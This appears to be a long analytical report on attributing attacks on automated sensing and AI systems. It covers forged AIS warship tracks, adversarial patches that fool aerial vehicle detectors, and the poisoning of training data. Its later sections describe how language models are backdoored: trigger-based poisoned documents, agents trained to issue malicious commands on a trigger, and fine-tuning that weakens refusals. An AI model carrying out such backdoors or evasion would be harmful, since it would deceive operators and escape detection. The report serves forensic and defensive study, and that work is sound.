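The War Zone also cites a USNI News finding that MarineTraffic got the positions of Defender and Evertsen from a receiver in Chornomorsk, near Odesa. If that station supplied the whole track, it reported positions roughly three times as far away as a shore antenna normally reaches. Either someone near Chornomorsk transmitted forged messages, or someone inserted the reports into the station's data without using a radio.

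### How Bergman found the other tracks

Bergman began with nine tracks that he knew to be false. They showed Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres in the Baltic on 4 and 5 February 2021. A Swedish newspaper had reported the tracks, and the navy had confirmed that the positions were wrong. AIS messages contain much more than a ship's identity and position, because ships also use the system to coordinate their transmissions. Bergman found a pattern in this extra information that was specific to the false tracks. His article does not describe the pattern. The omission makes it harder for a forger to correct the mistake, but it also prevents readers from checking his search.

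He then searched a global database for the same pattern. It appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021, often mixed with normal reports from the same ship.

Another clue was that only shore stations, and no satellites, had reported the suspect positions. A station in Gdynia, Poland, had supposedly received a signal from a ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away. One such report would prove little, because atmospheric conditions can carry AIS signals beyond the horizon (Renaud, Iphar and Napoli, 2025, *Attention-Aware Graph Neural Network Modeling for AIS Reception Area Prediction*). In other cases the receiver was close to the false position, so the distance was not suspicious.

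The strongest evidence came from two European satellites. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud. It passes over any place in Europe about every other day and reliably shows vessels longer than 50 metres. Sentinel-2 takes optical images, but less often. On 18 September 2020, AIS placed the 100-metre American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen in the North Sea, but the radar image showed only two much smaller fishing trawlers nearby. Five days later the ship's track entered the Baltic, and four days after that it sent normal reports from off Virginia, too far away to reach in that time. AIS had also placed six warships, including the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth, off Ireland on 17 September, but an optical image of the area showed none of them.

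Bergman found images for suspect tracks of 15 vessels from seven countries, and none of the images showed the vessel where its track placed it. Images did show the same vessels when they sent normal reports, so he had good reason to think he would have seen them on the suspect tracks if they had been there.

How much these 15 reveal about the others depends on how typical they are. If they were a random sample of independent cases, up to 18 percent of the flagged vessels could still be mistakes, because a search with that error rate would produce 15 correct results out of 15 about one time in 20. Six of the 15 came from one false flotilla off Ireland, and counting it as a single case raises the limit to about 26 percent. Some of the most alarming tracks remain unconfirmed, including one that put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad. No satellite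 image coincided with it, and Bergman doubted it mainly because a real incursion would have made news.

### Why a fault does not explain the tracks

Broken AIS equipment also produces false positions. In *HMS Defender* (Bateman, 2021), Bergman says that some units consistently shift or flip their coordinates, which puts ships in the Himalayas or Antarctica. A real ship is still transmitting somewhere, and analysts can usually work out where. The false naval tracks stayed on water, mostly in ports and busy areas where warships tend to switch on AIS. A defect in one ship's transmitter could not put the same unusual pattern into the messages of nearly 100 ships, almost all of them military and drawn from many navies.

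An accident elsewhere in the chain is harder to exclude, but deliberate fabrication is much more likely. In 1979 exercise data appeared on NORAD's live displays, and a naval simulator connected to a public site by mistake could put believable warships on a map. But such a leak would have had to continue for eleven months, appear at several receiving stations, and show Defender and Evertsen leaving Odesa on the day they arrived there.

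### Why the evidence did not name an author

The British defence ministry confirmed that someone had manipulated the tracks of the Queen Elizabeth's group. According to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Bergman did not know who was responsible or how the data had entered the databases. He first suspected a single shore station, then found the false reports at several. He wrote that more information linking each position to a particular antenna could help trace the source.

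The companies that run the databases were better placed to find out. They can normally see which contributor delivered a report, when it arrived and from what internet address. If several independent receivers near Chornomorsk had reported the false Defender at the same moment, a forged radio signal would be the likely cause. If only one station had reported it, that would suggest the false data entered through that station's data link. Neither finding would identify the person responsible. Anyone within range could have sent a forged radio signal, and either the station's owner or an intruder who had taken over the account could have invented the data.

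Most commentators therefore argued from motive. On 22 June, an editor's note in RNT Foundation's *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* (2021) took Russia's responsibility for granted. But two weeks later the foundation published Goward's *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship* (2021), which considered Russia, the NATO crews and an unknown third party, and found a means and a motive for each. Russia might have wanted to show off its electronic warfare, the crews to annoy or confuse the Russians, and an outsider simply to cause trouble.

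Bergman's later findings make it less likely that the ships' crews sent the false tracks. The crews would have had to produce the same pattern as the Swedish tracks, which the Swedish navy disowned, and satellites would probably have picked up at least some of their transmissions. But the findings do little to show whether Russia or a third party was responsible.

The choice of ships is weak evidence that Russia faked the tracks. All but two of the nearly 100 vessels came from NATO or countries allied with it, and Bergman saw a clear focus on Russian waters and those around Crimea. Yet he lists only 11 NATO and allied warships whose false tracks entered those waters. Most of the other tracks were uneventful, and he suggests that they might have been tests or attempts to undermine trust in the data. The two vessels from outside NATO and its allies were Russian warships that appeared to enter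 Ukrainian and Polish waters. Russia could have added them to hide its role, or someone with no loyalty to either side could have invented all of the tracks.

Motive adds little evidence about who forged the tracks, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose Russia, if it were forging tracks, would have an 80% chance of placing some near Crimea, and a hoaxer looking for attention would have a 40% chance. Seeing tracks near Crimea then only doubles the odds of Russia against the hoaxer. Anyone who wanted Russia blamed would also choose those waters. Humphreys, the Texas navigation engineer, said the data fitted a pattern of Russian disinformation but that he could not say for sure who was responsible (UT Radionavigation Laboratory, 2021).

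### The real confrontation on 23 June

Four days after the false voyage ended, HMS Defender did sail past Crimea on her way to Georgia. Her AIS reports showed her about 1.8 nautical miles inside the 12-mile limit, in waters that Britain regards as Ukrainian and Russia as its own. Ripley reports in *Russia and UK trade war of words over Black Sea incident* that Russia announced a patrol vessel had fired warning shots and an aircraft had dropped four bombs in her path. The UK Ministry of Defence denied that anyone had fired on the ship or bombed her path. A BBC reporter on board counted more than 20 Russian aircraft.

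The false voyage resembled the real one that followed, so the two may appear connected. In RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, the naval analyst Peter Roberts treats them as separate incidents, but suggests that Russia may have forged the track to build a case that the ships were hostile. Goward suggests instead that the ships' crews may have staged a feint, but neither writer offers evidence beyond the timing.

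The real passage can be explained without the false track. Kormych and Malyarenko write in *Symbolism of Military Diplomacy* that documents found in Kent show the British government chose the route deliberately. Russian warships had been watching the group before it reached Odesa, so Russian commanders had better information than a public website provided. The published accounts contain no evidence that any of them believed the false track or acted on it. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021), a letter to parliament about the encounters of 23 and 24 June, does not mention the Evertsen's false voyage, but this is only weak evidence against a link because parliament had asked about the confrontation.

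Bergman thought the passage would have been more dangerous if Defender had switched off her AIS, because a forger could then have shown her closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively. Britain could answer such a forgery with the ship's own AIS reports. But those reports carried no more proof of their origin than forged ones would have, so the journalist on board was arguably a better witness.

### Machine detection of false tracks

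*A Hybrid Framework for Maritime Surveillance* catches crude forgeries by flagging any ship that appears to exceed 50 knots or cross land, but a forged track that stays at sea and moves at a destroyer's ordinary speed passes both tests. Renaud and colleagues train a neural network to predict where a given station can receive AIS, accounting for terrain and weather. This kind of check might have flagged the ship near Kiel whose signals the Gdynia station supposedly received, but it would not catch a forger who named a station near the invented ship as the receiver.

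Bergman could search for a pattern because a navy had confirmed nine false tracks. Developers of learned detectors rarely have confirmed examples, so they often make their own. For example, the June 2026 benchmark *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* generates its anomalies from equations, with a language model as a scorer. A high score on such data shows that a detector recognises what its designers thought an anomaly would look like.

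Researchers who study real traffic have no confirmed record of which tracks were false. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) looks for implausible jumps in ships' reported positions and keeps only those that several ships share. In busy waters, harmless data gaps and sudden jumps back to port still pass this filter, and the method would miss a lone invented warship whose track never jumps. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a global study of navigation spoofing at sea, gives no false-alarm or miss rates because no set of confirmed cases exists to measure them against.

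Abdul Razak and colleagues do report error rates, for a method that ignores the track and examines the radio signal. Small imperfections in each transmitter leave a fingerprint that a forger cannot change by editing the message. A neural network turns each message into a set of features, and the detector measures how far these lie from the stored fingerprints. The detector then keeps a running total, like the alarm that Murguia and Ruths analysed. Each message adds $\ln(0.095/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the share of known genuine messages that lie even farther from the stored fingerprints. A typical message subtracts about 1.66, and one stranger than 99 percent of genuine messages adds about 2.25. The alarm is set at 37, so seventeen such strange messages in a row would trigger it, which takes between half a minute and three minutes.

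The team recorded ships in the Bosphorus in September 2026 and tested the detector at least ten days after storing the fingerprints. The detector caught 88.8 percent of 50-message runs from ships without a stored fingerprint and raised false alarms on 5.3 percent of runs from ships with one. The team had to reset the alarm threshold on recent traffic to get these results; with the old threshold, the false alarm rate was 20.9 percent. Even at 5.3 percent, there would be about 60 false alarms for every forgery caught if one run in 1,000 came from a forger.

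The researchers simulated identity theft by scoring one ship's real transmissions against another ship's fingerprint. The detector caught 98.4 percent of these cases and raised false alarms on 4.9 percent of genuine runs. It caught only 58 percent when an unknown ship claimed the identity of the ship whose signal most resembled its own. The labels came from the identity numbers in the messages, so a ship that was already using a false number would appear in the records under that number.

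Warships would be difficult to enrol because they use AIS only occasionally. The method also needs a recording of the radio signal, and a track typed into a database has none. A website that required recordings could reject such a track for lacking one, but a website that accepts only decoded text cannot use the method.

Humphreys has suggested adding a digital signature to every AIS message. This would make it much harder for an outsider to invent a voyage for someone else's ship, but a crew could still send false positions for its own ship with valid signatures. Global Fishing Watch found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false positions in the Black Sea between January and May 2023, probably to hide visits to Russian ports.

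## Objects altered to deceive image recognition

An AI system can misread a genuine photograph if someone has altered the object in it. This kind of evasion leaves the camera working, the link secure and every digital signature valid. Researchers can reliably deceive models by altering stored pictures. It is less certain that an altered vehicle will deceive a model when photographed from the air, or that an investigator could tell such an attack from a model's ordinary mistakes.

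### How a small change alters a model's answer

A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. Training divides all possible pictures into classes, with boundaries between them. A very simple model would multiply each value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, add up the results and report a launcher if the score is above zero:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

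An attacker who knows the weights can lower each value that has a positive weight and raise each value that has a negative one. If he changes every value by *ε*, the score falls by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a picture of a launcher scores 50. Changing every value by one step in whichever direction lowers the score, a change too small for a person to notice, reduces it by about 197, so the model no longer detects a launcher. Random noise of the same size would usually change the score by less than 1, because its effects largely cancel out. Modern networks are more complicated, but small changes add up in much the same way. So camera noise is unlikely to be the cause when a model gets a clear picture badly wrong. A more likely innocent explanation is that the object looks unlike anything in the training data.

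### Altered files, printed patterns and decoys

In a digital attack, the attacker edits the picture after the camera has taken it. The change can be too slight to see, but it leaves a difference between the camera's original and the file the model received. The attacker also needs access to the network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that an intruder with such access could probably do something more destructive. They consider the attack more realistic when one service collects images and sends them to another for processing.

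A printed pattern changes the scene rather than the image file. It has to work after printing, in sunlight and at a distance, so it is usually bold enough for a person to notice. Because it appears in the original frames, comparing files won't reveal it. The main evidence is the print itself, which investigators can examine only if they can get to the vehicle.

Ordinary decoys and camouflage deceive people as well as models, and using them requires no knowledge of the model. An inflatable launcher may be recognizable as a decoy because it has no engine heat and leaves no wheel tracks. Nets can hide a real vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Egger's *Modern camouflage in real world testing* reports that the Swiss procurement office armasuisse spent two weeks in summer 2025 testing camouflage that makes objects harder to detect in visible light, infrared and radar. Ordinary camouflage can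 also overlap with alterations aimed at models. *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, an article by the camouflage manufacturer Saab, describes nets printed with patterns that could make a model classify a tank as a tree.

### Tests on real vehicles in 2021 and 2022

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on or around three real cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector and designed each pattern using earlier pictures of the same street or car park. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. Patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof generally worked better than strips on the ground around the car.

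Covering the roof with any pattern may have caused some of that drop. The team did not film the cars with a random pattern to check this, but they did make the comparison digitally. Random patterns reduced the detector's confidence by 22 to 51 percent, and the best designed patterns reduced it by 71 to 88 percent.

Hartnett and four colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got the opposite result in the California desert. They fixed printed patterns 1.2 metres square to a Jeep, placed others along its route and filmed from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. In 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended. The patterns did work in close-up phone pictures and when the team inserted them digitally into the desert footage.

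The most likely explanation is size. One pattern was designed to cover 48 metres of ground in satellite pictures, 40 times the width of the print. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 percent of its size cancelled its effect. The team varied the size during design, but only between half and double. Du and colleagues designed their patterns at roughly the size at which they would appear. The two tests are therefore consistent. A pattern designed for a known scene and distance can work, but probably not far outside those conditions.

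In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2022, the same RAND team and two co-authors concluded more broadly that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were operationally infeasible (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The attacks require too much knowledge of the model and often depend on impractical ways of reaching it. Older techniques are often cheaper and more effective. The finding covers only attempts to hide objects, so it does not settle whether a pattern could make a harmless truck look like a launcher.

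### What the 2026 experiments add

Attackers have since come to need less detailed knowledge of the system they target. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attacked aircraft detectors using only the detectors' outputs. Their program places four plain coloured squares on each aircraft in a picture, checks how confident the detector is, and keeps adjusting the positions and colours that work best. The main versions of the method hid 71 to 95 percent of 407 aircraft, depending on the detector. The detectors missed 1 to 5 percent of the same aircraft without any squares and 3 to 11 percent with random noise instead of squares.

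The team then stuck squares of coloured paper on four metal model aircraft under a fixed camera, and the detector missed all four. With only four attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 47 percent. An attacker would also have to submit many trial pictures to the detector and see the results, which the owner of a military system would presumably not allow. He could practise on a similar detector, but the squares might not work as well on the real one.

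Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got a much weaker result with a single pattern meant to work on any vehicle. They measured which colours their printer could produce, designed the pattern using only those colours, and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles at distances that imitated a drone's height. None of the 21 attempts within the intended range succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3 percent. The rate in their simulations was 12.1 percent, so the test cannot show that printing made the attack less effective. The photographs came from seven separate poses, and if each pose counts as one independent attempt, the upper limit rises to about 35 percent.

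In the simulations, the pattern's success depended heavily on the viewpoint. Against one model, it succeeded in 69.1 percent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 3.6 percent from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded at angles of more than 60 degrees from vertical.

Other results from 2026 are weaker evidence about real vehicles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports success in every physical test, but there were few tests, all using images projected onto 3D-printed scenes. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, present new digital results, but their table of physical results repeats the figures of Du and colleagues, whom they cite. Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee as independent evidence that printed patterns work worse than digital ones, but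 the physical data are Du and colleagues' from 2021.

RAND's finding is therefore still partly true. Attackers now need less knowledge, but how well printed patterns work still depends heavily on distance and angle, and neither Guo's team nor Shrestha's tested a full-size vehicle. A tarpaulin is also still cheaper. But a pattern may appeal to an attacker whose opponent relies on software to choose which pictures people look at. In the Maven Smart System, for example, a vehicle that the software misses gets no box for a person to review, so people may never notice even a conspicuous pattern on its roof.

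### Telling a crafted pattern from an ordinary mistake

Suppose an analyst learns from another source that a truck was parked in a yard where the model detected nothing. The stored frame shows a coloured square on the truck's roof. The square might be a pattern designed to deceive the model, an advertisement or a repair.

The analyst can replace the square in the picture with a plain one of the same size and run the model again. If the model still misses the truck, the pattern on the square was probably not the cause. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, their printable pattern defeated one model in 12.7 percent of cases, and a plain grey square defeated it in 8.2 percent. At these rates, by Bayes' rule, a missed truck with something on its roof would multiply the odds of a crafted pattern by only about 1.5. Another model, which searches for objects that match a written description,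 failed in about a third of cases when the vehicle carried an ordinary cargo marking.

Even if the model finds the truck once the analyst has replaced the square, the square may have been an innocent design that confused the model by chance. Someone could also have poisoned the training data so that the model ignores any vehicle with that square.

Another picture from a different height or angle can help, because printed patterns often stop fooling the model when the view changes. But ordinary mistakes also depend on the view. A truck full of pipes may resemble a launcher from above but not from the side. A crafted pattern is more likely if the model recognises similar unmarked trucks from the original angle and misses only the marked one.

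A second sensor, such as one that works at another wavelength, can reveal the mistake but not its cause. A printed pattern does not hide a warm engine from an infrared camera or a steel body from radar. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different sensors, image resolutions and sampling rates to make an attack harder. An attacker can respond with a camouflage net that works at several wavelengths.

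Investigators can also compare the outputs of differently trained models. A pattern that Shrestha and colleagues designed for one model raised its failure rate 15.2 percentage points above the rate with an ordinary decal of the same size. On a second model, the increase was only 3.2 points. If one model misses the truck and several others find it, the truck may carry a pattern designed for the first model, or that model's training data may have a gap. If models trained on different data all make the same mistake, a decoy or a genuinely misleading object becomes more likely. The comparison is less useful against an attacker who designs a pattern using several models. *VFACamou* (2026), which describes clothing patterns meant to hide people from drones, reports that they worked against eight detectors.

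Analysts can also look for the same pattern elsewhere, as Bergman did with the false ship tracks. Dirt and repairs differ from truck to truck, so an identical square on six trucks that the model missed would be suspicious, although a company logo would look identical too. To tell a deceptive pattern from a logo, analysts can paste the square into pictures of other vehicles. A pattern designed to work on any vehicle should make the model miss many of them, while most logos should not. An attacker can avoid this test by making a different pattern for each vehicle, as Guo and colleagues did for each aircraft. Woo and Lee suggest checking consecutive video frames for unusual changes in the model's response, but the model's confidence also changes when a vehicle drives into shade.

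An attacker who knows which tests to expect can include them in the design. He chooses the pattern *δ* that gives the lowest average score over many random conditions *t*, such as different heights, angles, lighting and models:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_t\,[\,s(x, \delta, t)\,]$$

Here *x* is the scene and *s* is the model's score for the vehicle. The more conditions the pattern has to cover, the weaker it tends to be. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on 24 simulated pictures from almost directly above. An unrestricted digital pattern made for one picture removed 47 percent of the vehicle pixels outside the pattern, while a printable pattern designed to work on every vehicle removed 3 percent. An attacker who can predict the camera's position, as he might for a satellite on a known orbit, does not need such a general pattern. Pictures taken from an angle he did not expect are therefore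 the most useful to an investigator.

### Working out the attack method

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions to learn about attacks from the inputs they alter. Different attack methods can leave different patterns of changes. One common method changes every brightness value by the same amount, while others concentrate their changes where they most affect the model's output. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) tried to tell apart methods that calculate how a model's output responds to each input value.

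Investigators seldom have the unaltered picture, so they must first estimate what the attacker changed. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) does this with a network trained to remove the alteration. The estimate can also show which parts of the picture the attacker was trying to affect.

*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) trains a network to name the attack method and its settings. Using a fingerprint extracted from the altered picture with JPEG compression, the network was right 85.05 percent of the time for methods represented in its training data. The paper gives no comparable accuracy for unknown methods, which it discusses only as a possible extension. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list would give a new method the name of an old one. The experiments also concern digital changes,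 and a camera high above a printed pattern would blur much of the fine detail on which such a fingerprint depends.

Even a correct attribution usually identifies the tool rather than the person who used it. Hartnett and colleagues made their patterns with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source software library, and Du and colleagues published their code. If every suspect could have downloaded the same tool and was equally likely to use it, finding its traces does not help investigators distinguish between them. An attacker may also choose a tool that investigators associate with someone else.

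Knowing which model the attacker designed the pattern for could be more useful. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) examines whether an altered image reveals this. If a pattern worked only against a model that its owner had never released, investigators could look for people who had access to the model or a stolen copy. But a pattern designed on a public model may also work on a private one, so success against the private model does not prove that anyone had access to it.

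The vehicle carrying a printed pattern may be better evidence of who is responsible than the pattern itself. If the pattern hides a military launcher, the force that operates the launcher is the obvious suspect. If it makes a civilian truck look like a launcher, the driver may know nothing about it, and someone else may have put it there to provoke a strike. Investigators would then have to find out who had access to the truck and where the print came from.

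## Poisoned training data and planted documents

Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns, whereas a printed pattern on a truck's roof misleads a model trained on untampered data. The attacker may have finished long before anyone uses the model. An investigator then has to search the training data for the cause, which for a large language model can mean billions of sentences. Retrieval contamination, in which an attacker plants a false document for the system to find, is usually easier to trace because the document may still be where the system found it. In both cases, finding the false material is much easier than finding out who planted it.

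### The 250-document experiment

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, mostly from the public web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its pretraining text, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text.

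*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports tests of data poisoning by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Some of the smaller models were also trained on half or double their usual amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

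A poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. In this case the behaviour was gibberish, which the team measured by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

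With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. In the largest model's training text, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In two smaller experiments, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one, researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that the models would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

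The main result concerns a crude effect, gibberish output, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without further training. An analyst would notice gibberish at once but would have no such warning from a fluent summary that left out one missile battery. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether subtler behaviour would take more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The team also put the poison straight into the training data, bypassing any filtering, which should fairly easily catch pages that end in hundreds of random tokens.

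*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) answers part of this. The team trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor survived the clean training, and the agents issued a malicious command when they met the trigger. Larger models did so more often. In most runs, 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned, which is far more than 250 documents, and the effect weakened sharply when the team planted less. Purposeful sabotage may therefore take more poisoned documents than making a model produce gibberish. The team did not repeat the 250-document test, so the experiment does not show whether that number is enough for more complicated behaviour.

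The attacker also has to get his documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines public discussion pages as a way to do this, and introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text would survive web crawling and data cleaning. The paper concludes that such attacks are feasible, but that planted text won't necessarily reach the model.

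### Why poisoning looks like ordinary bad data

Someone could upload the pictures from the first section, which show missile launchers with a pale square on the roof and the label "truck", to a public image collection in 2024. A contractor could copy the collection in 2025, and an army could train a model on it in 2026. If a launcher with a pale square drove past a drone in 2028, the model would label it a truck. By then, the uploader's account may have disappeared, and the contractor may no longer know where each picture came from. Investigators of satellite-navigation spoofing can compare a transmitter's activity with drone attacks on the same night, but they can't make a similar comparison using the date of an upload made four years before the error.

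*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls this delay "dormant poisoning". An attacker can prepare the effect before a crisis and leave it inactive until then. Meanwhile the defenders cannot be sure that their model is clean.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning. If one picture in 100,000 shows a vehicle with a pale square, a random test of 10,000 pictures has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Even then, the resulting error would go unnoticed among the model's ordinary mistakes. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored within a point of unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks.

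The same error can arise without an attacker. If a photographer took most of the truck pictures at a depot where every truck has a white recognition panel on its roof, the model may learn that a pale square means "truck" and miss a launcher marked with one. An investigator who opened the training set would find real trucks under the depot's panels but launchers labelled as trucks under an attacker's squares. This difference is not conclusive, because tired labellers also mistake launchers for trucks, and in clean-label attacks every label is correct and only the pictures have been subtly altered.

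Language models can also pick up bad behaviour from innocent data. Fine-tuning on widely used, harmless-looking instructions can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples most likely to be responsible. These included records of software tools failing to run and arithmetic word problems, neither of which looks like sabotage.

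A strange trigger is better evidence of intent, since ordinary text seldom teaches a model to react to a meaningless string of characters. An attacker can also avoid this clue. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking file paths worked much better as triggers than a rare string. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts when neither appeared anywhere in the training text, so a search of the text for the bad behaviour would find nothing.

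Bouaziz and colleagues propose their backdoor technique as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained a model on their data. An investigator who found such a backdoor would know that somebody planted it deliberately, but the purpose might be to protect a copyright.

### Working back from one error

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to trace one wrong answer to the training examples that caused it. The investigator starts with the picture of the launcher and the false label "truck". For each training example, a program estimates how the model's parameters would shift if the model unlearned that example. Poisoned examples all train the model toward the same error, so their shifts are similar. The program uses these similarities to divide the training set into two groups.

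Next, the program makes a copy of the model and trains the copy to have no opinion about one group while keeping its answers on everything else. The investigator shows the copy the launcher again. If *p* is the probability that a model assigns to the false label, its loss is

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

A low loss means that the model is confident in the error. The program clears the group as innocent if

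$$\ell_{\text{copy}} \le \ell_{\text{original}}$$

that is, if the copy is at least as confident in the error without that group. The program then sets the cleared group aside, divides the remaining examples in two and repeats the test. When it can clear nothing more, the examples that are left are the suspects.

In one experiment, Shan and colleagues poisoned a model that sorts small images into ten classes. The average losses show how clear the signal can be. The last column gives these losses as probabilities.

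| What the model has unlearned | Loss | Confidence in the false label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.09 | 91% |
| An innocent group | 0.02 | 98% |
| A poisoned group | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Unlearning innocent examples strengthens the error because poison then makes up a larger share of what the model has learned. The method tests groups because a single poisoned example usually contributes very little. An older technique, the influence function, evaluates examples one at a time. On the same small pictures, its precision and recall were below 69 percent, and on a larger collection it had not finished after 15 days.

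Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the new method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it flagged at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples (its recall). In the experiment on small pictures, 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures were poisoned. At the published rates, the method would flag about 4,970 pictures, of which about 25 would not be poisoned. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one machine.

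The method requires the model, the whole training set, the details of the training process and the exact input that caused the error. An army that trained its own model and stored its drone footage might have all four. An army that bought access to a company's model would need the company's help, and the company might have bought some of its data from suppliers who kept no records.

Investigators also can't trace an error until someone notices it. If the system missed a launcher, for example, the trace can begin only after another source reveals the launcher.

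### Whether tracing can separate sabotage from a mistake

Shan and colleagues also used their method to check whether poisoning had caused an error at all. If a model misreads a picture because of an evasion attack or an ordinary weakness, no particular group of training examples should be responsible, and unlearning either group should disturb the error. The program therefore reports that poisoning was not the cause if it cannot clear either group in the first round. It raised no false alarms in tests on 100 examples from each of four evasion attacks and 100 ordinary mistakes for each of the five datasets.

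This is an unusually good result for a test that separates manipulation from error. But the ordinary mistakes were individual pictures that a sound model got wrong, and the team did not try a batch of pictures mislabelled by accident. If a tired labeller had marked 500 launchers as trucks, those pictures would affect the model much as poison does. Unlearning them would remove the error, so the program would presumably flag them. The program can identify the data responsible for an error, but it can't determine whether someone mislabelled that data on purpose, because the effect on the model doesn't depend on intent.

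An attacker who knows the method can try to defeat it by disguising the poison as normal data or surrounding it with harmless decoys. Shan and colleagues tested both tactics in simulation. They report in their summary that the attacker's best countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4 percent, although one of their tables shows precision falling from 99.8 to 94.1 percent. In that case the disguise also cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 21 percent.

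Shan and colleagues worry more about a false flag, in which an attacker constructs an input that leads the program to wrongly identify an innocent supplier's data as poisoned. They therefore want a reliable provenance record and a human check before anyone assigns blame.

### Tracing in larger and shared models

Researchers have since extended the idea to federated learning, in which several parties train one model together without handing over their data, as allied armies might do with classified pictures. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics, a method that tries to trace an error to the participants who caused it. Identifying a participant comes closer to attribution than identifying a set of pictures, although an intruder may have taken over an honest participant's computer.

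For large language models, the main tool is an influence estimate, which asks how far a training example pushed the model towards a particular output. A simple version compares two lists of numbers, called gradients. One describes how training on the example would shift the parameters, and the other how training on the bad output would shift them:

$$s = g_{\text{example}} \cdot g_{\text{output}}$$

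If a training example would shift two parameters by 3 and 1, and the bad output would shift them by 2 and 1, the score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. An example that would shift them by −1 and 2 scores 0 and is a less likely cause. Real models have billions of parameters, so Reddy and colleagues calculate gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compress them heavily. This let them process 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

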